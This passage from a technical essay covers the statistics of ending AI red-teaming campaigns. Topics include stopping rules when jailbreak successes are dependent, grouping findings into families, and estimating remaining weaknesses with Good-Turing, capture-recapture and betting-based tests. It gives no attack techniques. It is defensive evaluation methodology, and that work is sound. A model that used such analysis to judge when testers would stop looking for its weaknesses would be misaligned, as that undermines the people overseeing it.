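Suppose each streak in Log A comes from a single weakness that the team exploited several times. The 12 successes then fall into five families, or groups of findings that exploit the same weakness. Counting only the first finding in each family leaves successes in rounds 4, 13, 22, 30 and 37, none of which are consecutive. A random order of five successes and 35 failures would have no consecutive successes 57% of the time, so the record no longer shows this sign of dependence.

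Grouping also changes the threshold. If the team treats the success rate as constant, 12 successes in 40 rounds give a probability of 0.30, and under the odds rule the team should wait for the last three rounds. Five successes give a probability of 0.125, and the team should wait for the last seven or eight. What the team counts as a success can therefore matter more than errors in the estimates.

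There is no single correct number of families. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to write more than 150,000 descriptions of the strategies in their record, grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and then reduced the clusters to 27 strategies. The average attempt used about four of the 27, so the groups overlap. A team could still be finding new clusters long after it had stopped finding new strategies.

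Grouping attacks automatically by similar wording can also produce errors. Both competition studies linked attacks whose texts were sufficiently alike, then treated all attacks connected by a chain of links as one group. This method can group two quite different attacks because a third resembles both. It can also separate attacks that exploit the same weakness but are worded differently. Human reviewers can judge whether attacks share a weakness, but they may be tempted to merge findings made close together in time. A team can reduce this risk by fixing the grouping rule before the campaign and hiding the dates from whoever applies it.

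Grouping by family removes the streaks caused by reuse but introduces exhaustion, because each family counts only once. How much this lowers later probabilities depends on how many families remain, which the team has to estimate separately.

### Why a short log cannot establish independence

A high p-value doesn't show that rounds are independent, because the test can easily miss real dependence in a short log. Suppose each success raises the chance of success in the next round to 50%, compared with 21% after a failure. This dependence is strong, but among 40-round logs with 12 successes, the shuffling test would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 54% of the time.

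A log with fewer successes provides even less evidence about dependence. In the earlier of Anthropic's two 2025 reports of human testing, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. A log of that campaign would contain only failures, so it couldn't show whether one success makes another more likely.

Comparing neighbouring rounds also misses delayed effects, such as when a tester reuses a method two weeks after finding it. The team could compare rounds further apart, or compare testers and categories, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The team should choose its main check before looking at the results.

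A common cause may not be detectable from a single log. If a model breaks in 30% of rounds throughout a campaign, the log looks the same whether the team knew that rate beforehand or had to learn it along the way. Only a team that had to learn the rate should change its forecast after each result. To see how much the rate differs between models, that team needs logs from several comparable campaigns.

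A team can also make independence more plausible by asking the developer not to patch the model, keeping the judge and the budget fixed, and stopping testers from sharing what they find. However, testers who can't build on one another's successes will probably find fewer jailbreaks.

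## What dependence does to the rule, and how to repair it

When testers share what they find, there will be some dependence between rounds. The team can still use the odds rule, switch to a rule that allows for the dependence, or change what it counts as a round or a success. The odds rule does badly in some of these campaigns, but in others it wins more often than its formula predicts.

### Three ten-round campaigns

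Suppose a new model breaks either in 5% of rounds or in 35% of rounds, and the team thinks the two equally likely. The rate stays the same throughout the campaign, and the rounds are linked only because they share it. A team that ignores this link uses the average rate of 20%. The odds are then 0.25 per round and add up to one over the last four rounds, so the team stops at the first success from round 7 on. It expects to win with probability 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, or 41.0%.

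In fact the team wins 17.1% of the time if the rate is 5% and 38.4% if it is 35%, an average of 27.8%. Successes are more bunched than the team assumed, so the last four rounds contain none in 49.7% of campaigns, instead of the expected 41.0%, and two or more in 22.6%, instead of 18.1%. If the team knew the true rate, it would stop at the first success when the rate is 5%, and at the first success in the last two rounds when it is 35%. It would then win 38.5% of the time overall.

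Now suppose testers reuse what works, so a round succeeds with probability 0.6 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. The long-run success rate is 3/7, or 42.9%, and we assume round 1 succeeds at this rate too. Each round then has odds of 0.75, and the sum of the odds, counted back from round 10, first passes one at round 9. The odds rule therefore stops at the first success in round 9 or 10. It would win 49.0% of campaigns if rounds were independent, but here it wins only 34.3%, because a success in round 9 has a 60% chance of being followed by another in round 10. Waiting for the final round wins 42.9% of the time, and no other rule does better.

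Patching has the opposite effect. If a patch cuts the chance of success to 0.05 in the round after a success, and the chance is 0.3 after a failure, the long-run success rate is 24%. The odds rule therefore again waits for the last four rounds. It wins 52.7% of the time, compared with the 42.1% predicted under independence. The best rule waits for the last three rounds and wins 53.6% of the time.

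| Link between rounds | Odds rule stops from | Promised wins | Actual wins | Best possible without extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Round 7 | 41.0% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| Reuse | Round 9 | 49.0% | 34.3% | 42.9% |
| Repair | Round 7 | 42.1% | 52.7% | 53.6% |

Common causes and reuse make successes cluster, so the final stretch of rounds more often contains none or several, and the rule fails in both cases. A team that suspects clustering should therefore not trust the theorem's probability of winning. Repair spaces successes out, which makes a single success in that stretch, and so a win, more likely. A team that suspects repair can use the ordinary rule with little loss.

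### Odds that depend on the last result

The reuse and repair campaigns are Markov chains: the chance of success in the next round depends only on the result of the current one. The odds rule compares the chance of exactly one more success with the chance of none. This comparison still works in a Markov chain if the team calculates both chances given the success it has just seen.

*Odds theorem in Markov-dependent trials with multiple selection chances* (Ano, Kakie and Miyoshi, 2011) defines the odds needed when rounds are dependent. After a success in round *i*, the conditional odds of a later round *j* are the probability that it succeeds divided by the probability that it fails, given that every other round after *i* fails. The sum of these odds over all later rounds equals the probability of exactly one more success divided by the probability of none.

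Let *a* be the chance of success after a success and *b* the chance after a failure, both constant. The conditional odds are then:

- for the next round, *a*/(1 − *b*), or *a*/(1 − *a*) if it is the last round of the campaign;
- for any round after that, *b*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)², or *b*/(1 − *b*) if it is the last.

If *a* equals *b*, the rounds are independent and all four expressions give the ordinary odds. The table shows their sums for the repair campaign, the reuse campaign and a third campaign in which streaks are equally persistent but start less often.

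| Round of the current success | Repair (*a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.3) | Reuse (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3) | Rarer streaks (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.053 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 1.286 | 0.778 |
| 7 | 1.082 | 1.531 | 0.827 |
| 6 | 1.663 | 1.776 | 0.877 |
| 5 | 2.245 | 2.020 | 0.926 |
| 4 | 2.827 | 2.265 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 3.408 | 2.510 | 1.025 |

In the repair campaign, the sum is at most one from round 8 on, so the team should stop at the first success in round 8 or later. In the reuse campaign, the sum is above one in every round except the last, round 10, so the team should wait until then.

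Ano and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind is optimal if the sum of conditional odds never rises during the campaign. With constant probabilities and at least three rounds, that holds exactly when *b* is at least *a*². The repair campaign easily meets this condition. The reuse campaign doesn't, because *b* is 0.3 and *a*² is 0.36, and its sum rises from 1.286 in round 8 to 1.500 in round 9. The threshold is still optimal there because a weaker condition is enough. Ano notes in his October 2026 paper that the sum only has to fall from above one to one or below and stay there.

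Other conditions are easier to check. In *Selecting the last success in Markov-dependent trials*, Hsiau and Yang (2002) completely solved the case where the transition probabilities are constant. According to *New developments of the odds theorem*, a threshold rule is optimal in that case if a success leads to another at most half the time. Hsiau and Yang also proved that a threshold rule is optimal even when the probabilities change from round to round, provided a success never makes the next one more likely than a failure would. So in a Markov chain, repair alone can move the threshold, but a threshold rule is still optimal.

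*Markov version of Bruss' odds-theorem* (Tamaki, 2006) gives conditions for a threshold to be optimal in campaigns that change steadily. The chance of success after a failure must never rise, and the chance of failure after a success must never fall or increase by larger steps over time. This could describe a campaign in which new methods become harder to find while old ones wear out at a slowing pace. But Tamaki treats failure as certain after the final round, and the jump to certainty counts as one of the increases. That jump violates the conditions in both the reuse and the repair campaigns, although a threshold is optimal in each. A team whose campaign fails Tamaki's conditions should therefore calculate the conditional odds before giving up on a threshold.

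### Accepting, refusing and accepting again

In the campaign with rarer streaks, the sum is below one from round 4 to round 8, rises above one in round 9 and falls to zero in round 10, so no single threshold fits. The table of conditional odds does not give the best rule either, because it compares stopping now only with stopping at the next success, and the team may do better by letting several successes pass.

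Backward induction finds the best rule in such cases by working back from round 10, as in the proof of the odds theorem. At each success, the team compares its chance of winning if it stops with its chance if it continues and plays as well as possible.

1. After a success in round 9, stopping wins with probability 0.4. Going on wins with probability 0.6, since the streak then reaches the last round.
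2. After a success in round 8, stopping wins with probability 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. Waiting for round 10 wins with probability 0.40, so the team should go on, although the conditional odds sum to only 0.778.
3. After a success in round 7, the streak will probably end before the last round. Stopping wins with probability 0.324 and going on with probability 0.300.

Continuing back to round 1 gives the full rule, which is to stop at a success in rounds 5 to 7 or round 10, but not in round 8 or 9. Hsiau and Yang's formula for persistent streaks gives the same two stretches of stopping rounds.

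The refinement is worth little here. The best rule wins 21.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for simply waiting for the last round. Ignoring the dependence is a bigger mistake than skipping the refinement. Because the long-run success rate is 20%, the ordinary odds rule has a calculated win rate of 41.0%, as it did in the common-cause campaign, but it wins only 18.7% of the time.

### Why streaks destroy the guarantee

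Ano proves that the 1/e guarantee cannot be extended to all Markov chains, even with a smaller positive constant in place of 1/e. He constructs campaigns in which successes almost always occur, but the tester can almost never tell which one is the last.

One such campaign has 60 rounds. Round 1 succeeds with probability 0.9975. After a success, the next round succeeds with probability 0.95, and after a failure with probability 0.0025. The campaign typically opens with a streak of about 20 successes, then starts failing and may not succeed again. All 60 rounds fail only 0.2% of the time.

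1. A team that stops before round 60 can win only if the next round fails. After a success, that has probability 5%.
2. A team that waits for round 60 can win only if that round succeeds. Either the opening streak has lasted all the way, with probability at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%, or a later streak is under way, with probability at most 0.0025/0.05, or 5%.
3. Adding these up and rounding up, no rule with one stop wins more than 15% of the time.

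An exact calculation shows that the best rule in this campaign is to wait for round 60, which wins 8.7% of the time. In other campaigns, the limit itself can be lower than 15%. If the probability of a success is 0.99 after a success and 0.0001 after a failure, the same argument limits the team's chance of winning to 3% in a campaign of 460 rounds. Extra stops help little, because each adds at most the probability that a streak ends at that round. With three stops, the limit in the 60-round campaign is 25%, compared with a guarantee of 73.2% when rounds are independent.

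These campaigns are extreme, and a red team would notice a streak of 20. But they show that when rounds are dependent, a team can be almost certain to find something even though no rule wins more than a third of the time, which cannot happen when rounds are independent.

Ano (2013), in *A Typical Lower Bound for Odds Problem in Markov-dependent Trials*, announced 1/e as a lower bound on the chance of winning in long campaigns where the conditional odds add up to about one at the threshold. Ano's 2026 paper limits this bound to a team that has just had a success in the round before the threshold. That team's chance of winning can differ a lot from its chance before the campaign. In the reuse campaign, the chance is 0.6 after a success in round 9, compared with 0.429 before the campaign.

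### When rare successes bring back 1/e

The same 2026 paper gives conditions under which the familiar results hold again as the number of rounds, *N*, grows very large. They apply to any late part of the campaign, such as the last 90% of its rounds.

- The chance of success after a failure shrinks towards zero, so successes are rare.
- The chance of success right after a success also shrinks towards zero, so successes are isolated.
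- The chances of success after a failure, added up between two points of the campaign, approach the natural logarithm of the later round number divided by the earlier one. The second half of the campaign, for instance, should have chances that add up to ln 2, or 0.69.
- The sum of conditional odds never rises.

The best threshold then approaches *N*/e and the chance of winning approaches 1/e, as in the secretary problem, which meets all four conditions. The limits for two and three stops also match those of the secretary problem. The limits agree because rare, isolated successes come to resemble a Poisson process.

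Successes need to be isolated as well as rare. Suppose streaks still start rarely, at the rate that Ano requires, but each success has a fixed 30% chance of being followed immediately by another. The threshold stays at *N*/e, but the success the team stops on is the last of its streak only 70% of the time, so the team's limiting chance of winning falls from 36.8% to 0.7/e, or 25.8%.

Successes may well be rare in a campaign against a resistant model, but the third condition is demanding because it requires the chance of a new success to fall roughly as one over the round number. These results also hold only in the limit of long campaigns, so they do not guarantee 1/e for a team with ten rounds. They are most useful as a reason to score findings so that successes are isolated.

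### A success rate the team has to learn

Conditional odds do not help with a common cause, because every earlier result, not only the last, is evidence about the rate. Ano analyses a campaign in which all rounds share one unknown success probability, and the team starts from a Beta distribution for it. If that distribution has parameters α and β, and the team has seen *s* successes by round *i* of *N*, the probability of exactly one more success divided by the probability of none is

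(α + *s*)(*N* − *i*) / (β + *N* − *s* − 1).

With α = β = 1, every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. In a ten-round campaign, if the first success comes in round 6, the ratio is 2 × 4/9, or 8/9, so a test that looks one success ahead favors stopping. If round 7 then brings a second success, the ratio is 3 × 3/8, or 9/8, and the same test favors continuing. The ratio rises because the second success increases the estimated success probability by enough to outweigh the loss of a round.

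The best rule, found by backward induction, depends on how many successes have already occurred, so it cannot be written as a fixed threshold. It stops at the first success if that comes in round 6 or later, at the second from round 8, at the third or fourth from round 9, and at any later one only in round 10. This rule wins 54.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the best fixed threshold, which is to wait for the last round.

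The one-step test gives the best rule in this campaign, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in others. *New developments of the odds theorem* explains that Ferguson proved the test optimal for any kind of dependence if the ratio can never rise from one success to the next. That condition fails here, because the ratio rises from 8/9 to 9/8. Ano gives an eleven-round campaign with α = 1 and β = 6 in which the test leads to the wrong decision. If the first success comes in round 4, the test's rule is to stop, which wins 33.1% of the time from there, while continuing wins 34.0%.

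Paindaveine's rule, which re-estimates the success rate at each success and needs no starting distribution, also makes exactly the same decisions as the best rule in the ten-round example. The two rules do not agree for every starting belief, and Paindaveine proves that no rule can be best for every success rate without being given the rate. The campaign with a rate of 5% or 35% shows the value of a more specific belief.

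| Rule | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Odds rule with the average rate | 27.8% |
| Best fixed threshold (round 8) | 29.0% |
| Paindaveine's rule | 29.6% |
| One-step test | 30.9% |
| Backward induction | 31.4% |
| Best rule for a team told the true rate | 38.5% |

Using the results better gains at most 3.6 percentage points over the odds rule. Knowing the true rate would add another 7.1 points. A team facing a strong common cause may therefore gain more from a short pilot test of the model than from a more elaborate stopping rule, provided the pilot is long enough to distinguish the two rates.

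### Counting only the first finding of each family

A team can often remove reuse by changing what it counts. In the reuse campaign, suppose each unbroken streak exploits one weakness and no weakness returns in a later streak. If only the first success of each streak counts, each round has a 4/7 × 0.3, or 17.1%, chance of revealing a new weakness. The ordinary odds rule then stops at the first new weakness from round 6 on. This is also the best rule for the rescored campaign, and it wins 57.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the best rule when every success counts.

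The odds rule's win rate differs from the predicted 40.4%, so the rounds are still dependent. But a new streak cannot start until the old one ends, which spaces families out as repair does and makes the rule win more often.

In one model, counting by family removes the dependence completely. Gnedin and Derbazi, in *The Last-Success Stopping Problem with Random Observation Times*, ask how an explorer with limited time can stop on discovering the last new species. The *k*-th specimen belongs to a new species with probability θ/(θ + *k* − 1), where a larger θ means more variety. This follows if each specimen repeats a known species with probability proportional to how often that species has appeared. Common species become more common, much as red-teamers reuse a method that works, but the chance that the next specimen is new does not depend on how many species the explorer has already found.

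The odds theorem therefore applies exactly, with odds of θ/(*k* − 1). Suppose a red team plans to end its campaign after 40 findings and estimates θ at 3, which means about eight or nine families. Summed backward from the last finding, the odds first reach one at finding 29. The team should stop at the first new family from that finding on, and it wins 38.4% of the time. As the number of findings grows, the share of findings to let pass approaches e^(−1/θ), which is 72% for this θ. The chance of winning approaches 1/e for every θ.

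The team must know the total number of findings to do this. Gnedin and Derbazi also let the total vary according to a negative binomial distribution, whose shape parameter ν is smaller when the total is less predictable. Looking one success ahead is optimal if and only if ν is at least θ, so it is not optimal when the total is too uncertain for the amount of variety. When ν equals θ, new species arrive as a Poisson process and the explorer needs only one cutoff time.

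The species model has no limit on the number of families, but the model being tested may have only a few weaknesses the team can find. Suppose there are six, and each round has a 60% chance of hitting one of them, chosen at random. The chance of a new family starts at 60% and falls by ten percentage points with each family found. The long-run odds rule does not apply, but the team can calculate the average chance of a new family in each round, which falls from 60% in round 1 to 23% in round 10. With these averages, the odds rule sets the threshold at round 8. The chance of stopping on the last new family would be 42.8% if the rounds were independent, but is actually 46.8%.

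The best rule wins 51.0% of the time. It is still a one-step rule, because the ratio of the probability of finding one more family to the probability of finding none can only fall as families and rounds run out. This is Ferguson's condition. But the rule depends on how many families the team has found, in the opposite direction from the rules for an unknown rate.

| Successes so far, including the current one | Rate of 5% or 35%: stop from | Any rate equally likely: stop from | Six families: stop from |
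|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 9 |
| 2 | Round 8 | Round 8 | Round 9 |
| 3 | Round 9 | Round 9 | Round 8 |
| 4 | Round 9 | Round 9 | Round 7 |
| 5 or more | Round 9 | Round 10 | Any round |

Many successes suggest a weak model with more to come if the rate is unknown, but they mean that few are left to find if there are only six families. A team that has found five families by round 7 should therefore go on in the first case and stop in the second.

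Counting by family also requires someone to decide immediately whether each finding belongs to a new family. It is hardly possible to hide the findings' dates from that person during a campaign. If they mistake a new family for an old one, the team may continue past the last real success.

### Longer rounds

Merging rounds into blocks weakens dependence that fades quickly. If the reuse team scores its ten rounds as five two-round blocks, a block succeeds with probability 66% after a successful block and 51% after a failed one. That gap of 15 percentage points is half the gap between single rounds. If the team waits for the last block, it wins 60% of the time.

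Part of that gain comes from making the target easier to hit. A developer that stops at the end of a block may start its retraining run a round later than necessary, and the score doesn't count the delay. A team that treated the whole campaign as one round would win whenever it found anything, but it would never save any time. Longer rounds make sense if a discovery takes several days of work, or if a method spreads through the team within a week and then wears out. A round should last as long as the effect does, and the team should choose its length without looking at the chance of winning.

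Merging rounds into blocks does not remove dependence due to a common cause, because the cause affects every round alike. In the campaign whose success rate is either 5% or 35%, the chance of success in the next round is 31% after a success and 17% after a failure. With two-round blocks, the figures are 51% and 25%. The gap grows from 14 percentage points to 26 because a block carries more information about the rate than a single round.

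### Choosing a model for the dependence

Conditional odds need no new scoring and little calculation, but they assume that a round's chance of success depends only on the previous result. They also need separate success rates after successes and after failures, which a short log estimates poorly. With the rates of 58% and 19% from the 40-round log, the best policy by backward induction is to wait for the last round of a ten-round campaign.

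But the 58% comes from only 12 rounds, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 85%. At 28%, with the other rate unchanged, conditional odds put the threshold at round 6. For almost half the campaign, therefore, the data can't determine whether to stop. A team in this position can calculate the best rule at both ends of the range and see how much it would lose by choosing the wrong one.

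Backward induction is the most flexible repair. It can handle an unknown rate, reuse, a limited number of families or a mixture of these, as long as the team can list everything that affects the chances of future success. For ten rounds with one unknown rate, it needs to track only the round number and the number of successes so far, which gives a few dozen cases. Tracking the last round's result as well at most doubles that number, and a computer can solve far larger problems. However, the calculation assumes that the team's model is correct.

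Modeling the dependence wrongly can do worse than ignoring it. Suppose a team in the six-family campaign mistakenly assumes that the success rate is constant and that every value of it is equally likely, and solves that model exactly. Under the resulting rule, the team waits longer the more families it finds, even though fewer remain to be found, and it wins 31.7% of the time. The ordinary odds rule, which ignores the dependence but uses the correct average success rate for each round, wins 46.8% of the time. Before the team replaces the odds rule, it should have evidence about whether a success makes further successes more or less likely.

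## Other rules for ending a campaign

The odds rule, repaired or not, is designed only to stop at the last success. Many teams end a campaign for other reasons. Another week may cost more than its findings are likely to be worth, few weaknesses may be left, or the team may already have enough evidence to report how well the model resists attack. Each of these reasons needs a different rule, and some of the rules work even when rounds influence one another.

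### When the next round is not worth its cost

A team that wants good value from its budget can continue as long as the chance of a discovery in the next round, multiplied by the value of a discovery, exceeds the cost of the round. The value is what the developer saves by learning of the weakness before release instead of after.

Suppose each week of the ten-round campaign costs 0.18 of a discovery's value. Week 8 is worth running because its success probability is 0.20, but week 9's is only 0.15, so the team stops after week 8, whether or not that week succeeds. The team can set this date before the campaign begins because the rounds are independent and it knows their probabilities.

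| Plan | Average weeks used | Average successful weeks | Value after costs, in discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after week 8 | 8.0 | 3.75 | 2.31 |
| Odds rule (first success from week 6) | 8.0 | 3.68 | 2.24 |
| Run all ten weeks | 10.0 | 4.00 | 2.20 |

The odds rule takes the same time on average as stopping after week 8 but finds slightly less, because it sometimes skips weeks 7 and 8 and sometimes runs weeks 9 and 10. In the last-success problem, though, stopping after week 8 is a poor plan because it wins only if week 8 succeeds and the next two weeks fail, which happens 15.3% of the time.

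Software developers have used rules of this kind for decades. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) traces them to a 1988 paper by Dalal and Mallows, who weighed the cost of testing against the expected loss from remaining faults. A 1990 Bell Labs paper, *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software*, includes lost business in the cost of testing and unhappy customers in the cost of release.

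A simple version assumes that the team finds faults at a steadily falling rate. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) uses three costs: fixing a fault during testing (c₁), fixing one after release (c₂) and testing for one unit of time (c₃). Finding a fault early saves c₂ − c₁. The best time to stop is therefore when

rate of new findings × (c₂ − c₁) = c₃.

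In the 30-day campaign, findings arrive at a rate of 2 × e^(−*t*/10) per day. If a day of testing costs 0.18 times what an early finding saves, the team stops just after the end of day 24, when the rate falls to 0.18. By then it can expect 18.2 of the 19.0 findings that the full 30 days would bring. If a day cost more than two findings save, the developer would not test at all under the same formula. That makes sense only if the developer has correctly estimated the cost of a jailbreak that hostile users find first.

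### When looking one round ahead misleads

Comparing only the next round's expected successes with its cost can end a campaign too early if the chance of success may rise again. Suppose the specialist with a success probability of 0.6 joins the ten-round team for an eleventh week. After week 8, the expected successes from week 9 are still below its cost, but weeks 9 to 11 together bring 0.85 expected successes for a cost of 0.54. If the team can't pause until the specialist arrives, it should continue through weeks 9 and 10, even though neither is worth its cost alone.

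The chance can also rise because the team learns something. Consider again the new model that breaks either in 5% or in 35% of rounds, with both rates equally likely, and let a round cost 0.22 of a discovery's value. The first round has a 20% chance of success, so a team that looks one round ahead never starts. A better plan is to run one round, quit if it fails, and run the other nine if it succeeds. After a success, each later round has a 31% chance of success, and the plan as a whole gains

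0.20 − 0.22 + 0.20 × 9 × (0.3125 − 0.22) = 0.147 discoveries.

The first round loses money on average, but it tells the team whether the remaining rounds are worth running.

The chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* confirms that looking one step ahead is enough in monotone problems, where stopping remains the better choice once it becomes so. The campaign with six families is monotone because the chance of finding a new family can only fall. At a cost of 0.18, the team should stop as soon as it has found five families, because that chance has then dropped from 20% to 10%. *Optimal stopping in software testing* (Morali and Soyer, 2003) derives a one-step rule for software that developers modify as they test it, again only under conditions on the losses.

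The weak points that red teams face also appear in the software literature. Dalal and Mallows (1990) note that their exact rules of 1988 assumed a known distribution of fault-finding rates. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, describe frozen code during testing as a common and usually unwarranted assumption. A developer who patches a model mid-campaign breaks the same assumption. A team that can't estimate its future chances of discovery at all can simply stop when discoveries become too slow. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) describes this cruder policy for automated testing, where the threshold might be ten new branches of code per 15 minutes. This policy also fails to account for chances that rise again.

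### Estimating the chance that the next finding is new

The cost rule needs an estimate of what further testing would bring. A team that sorts its findings into families can base this estimate on the number of families it has seen only once. If it has 40 findings, and six families have exactly one finding each, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding belongs to a new family is 6/40, or 15%.

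The estimate works because each of the 40 findings can be compared with the other 39. A finding is new compared with the rest only if its family has no other member, which is true of six of the 40. Because each comparison uses 39 findings instead of 40, the method slightly overestimates the chance that the next finding is new, on average by at most 1/40.

The team sets a limit in advance and stops when the estimate falls below it. With a limit of 6%, a team with 40 findings could stop if at most two families had exactly one finding each.

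Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the estimate for deciding when to release software because it errs on the side of caution. They tested it on a simulated program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true chance of meeting an unseen bug was 27.7%. After 50 reports, the figures were 8.1% and 7.7%. The estimate was too high on average, but in individual samples it was often too low. It was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples of 25 reports and 57% of samples of 50. In a case like this, a team that treats its own 15% as an upper limit would be right only slightly more than half the time.

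How far off could it be? *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate to study facts that appear once in training data, quotes a guarantee for *N* independent draws. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80/*N*).

For 40 findings the error bound is 0.83, which rules out almost nothing. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 10,000 findings. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but a human red team will rarely have enough findings for a firm guarantee.

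The estimate also depends on who produced the findings. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its conclusion to attackers who have similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas want reports from real users so that the estimate weights each defect by how many people run into it. For a red team, the 15% applies to the next finding by this team, using these methods. It doesn't predict how many attempts that finding will take, and a more skilled attacker may face quite different chances.

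The estimate also depends on how the team defines a family. Splitting families more finely usually creates more families with a single finding, which raises the estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing reasoning to the conditions that machine-learning systems encounter in use, treats the choice of categories as a key step.

### Why adaptive search biases the estimate

Good-Turing assumes that findings are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, but red-teamers don't work that way. Suppose a team has 30 findings, with six families seen only once, so the estimate is 20%. If the team then uses a familiar method to produce ten more findings in a family it already knows well, the estimate drops to 15%, although the team has learned nothing about the weaknesses it hasn't found.

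Researchers have studied this problem mostly in fuzzing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats bugs and stretches of program code as species, and generated inputs as the animals an ecologist catches. Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. AFL is adaptive, since it keeps inputs that reach new code and varies them to reach more. Böhme found that his estimates still had reasonably low bias, which shrank as AFL produced more inputs.

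Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns. The chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer learns, so early data make the rest of the campaign look less productive than it will be. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below a limit might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to get the true risk below that limit.

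Good-Turing can also badly overestimate the chance of a new discovery. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) studies what happens when one input makes many discoveries at once. For example, an input may run a thousand pieces of code that no earlier input reached. In the paper's illustration, the hundredth input raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability of new code becomes 1,021/100, or more than ten. The paper counts inputs instead of pieces. Only three of the 100 inputs reached code that no other input did, so the estimate is 3%.

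This correction made a large difference in non-adaptive tests on eight programs. For the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell below one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes. The corrected estimate fell below that level after 7.2 minutes, while the Good-Turing estimate took almost six hours. A red team can easily apply the same correction by counting a long conversation once, even if it exposes five new families.

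The correction didn't solve the problem of adaptive search. One existing estimator uses only the data since the fuzzer last saved a new input. In adaptive campaigns on the same programs, its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program. Another estimator's were too high by a factor of about 70 on average, and Lee and Böhme's correction reduced this to about 33. With errors that large in both directions, the choice of estimator could determine when the campaign ends.

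*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to test a simpler remedy, which is to wait until the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. If all species are equally common, the number still unseen is from then on no larger than the number seen once. Earlier researchers had suggested that the bias from adaptive search is also small by that point. Attanayake and colleagues will compare adaptive with random fuzzers, and use artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. They published the plan in February 2026, before they had results, so a red team has no good reason yet to rely on this signal.

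### Counting what two teams have in common

If two teams attack the same model separately, the overlap in their findings gives an estimate of the total number of families. Say team A finds 20 families and team B finds 15, 10 of which team A also found. Team A therefore found two thirds of team B's families. If it also found two thirds of all families, the total is 20 ÷ 2/3, or 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are left. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and seeing how many marked ones they catch again.

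A developer could use this estimate to decide whether to pay for a third team, and end the work if the estimated number of families left to find is below some limit. But the estimate is rough. Even if every assumption holds, the usual standard error here is about 3.4 families, which gives a range of roughly 25 to 36.

The main assumptions are that the teams work independently and that all families are equally easy to find. If some families are easier to find than others, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose a model has 20 easy families, each of which a team finds with probability 0.9, and 40 hard ones, each of which it finds with probability 0.1. On average, each team finds 22 families, and 16.6 families are found by both. The estimate would then be about 22 × 22/16.6, or 29, when the true number is 60. The overlap is large because both teams find most of the easy families.

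If the teams read the same papers or use the same tools, their findings will also overlap more than those of independent teams, which again makes the estimate too low. Dividing the harm categories between the teams reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. So a developer should give both teams the whole task and keep their results apart until the end.

Neither a Good-Turing estimate nor a capture-recapture total measures danger directly. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten defects that users can reach only through an obscure menu may threaten fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. The comparison is less reassuring for jailbreaks, because attackers look for obscure routes.

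### Betting against a claim about the model

A team that checks an estimate after every round, and stops as soon as it looks good, will sometimes stop on a lucky fluctuation. Suppose the team wants to show that fewer than 5% of attempts succeed. If each attempt had exactly a 5% chance, 59 attempts would all fail only 4.8% of the time, so a team that plans exactly 59 attempts and sees no success has fairly strong evidence. But a team that restarts its count after every success will eventually see 59 failures in a row even if the true chance is 5%, after about 392 attempts on average.

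An e-process avoids this problem and lets the team stop whenever it likes. It works like a series of bets against the claim the team wants to reject. The team starts with a stake of 1 and places bets that it can't expect to profit from if the claim is true. If the stake grows large, that is evidence against the claim.

Take the claim "every attempt has at least a 5% chance of success, whatever came before". After each attempt, the team multiplies its stake as follows:

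- after a failure, by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042;
- after a success, by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

If the chance of success is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. If the chance is higher, the average is below 1. The team stops and rejects the claim when its stake reaches 20. In a game that is fair or worse, a player who starts with 1 reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, however long the game lasts. The risk of wrongly rejecting the claim is therefore at most 5%, even if the team looks at the stake after every attempt.

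With no successes, the stake reaches 20 after 73 failures. With one success, it takes 112 failures, and with two it takes 151. The 73 failures are 14 more than the fixed plan needs, but a team that has a success on attempt 40 can continue with the same test.

The numbers 0.99 and 0.01 come from a guess that the true success rate is 1%. If that guess is right, the team needs about 120 attempts on average to reject the claim. If the true rate is 2%, it needs about 370. If the rate is 3%, the stake tends to shrink, so the team may never reject the claim even though it is false. The team can change its bet during the campaign, as long as it bases each new bet only on results it already has.

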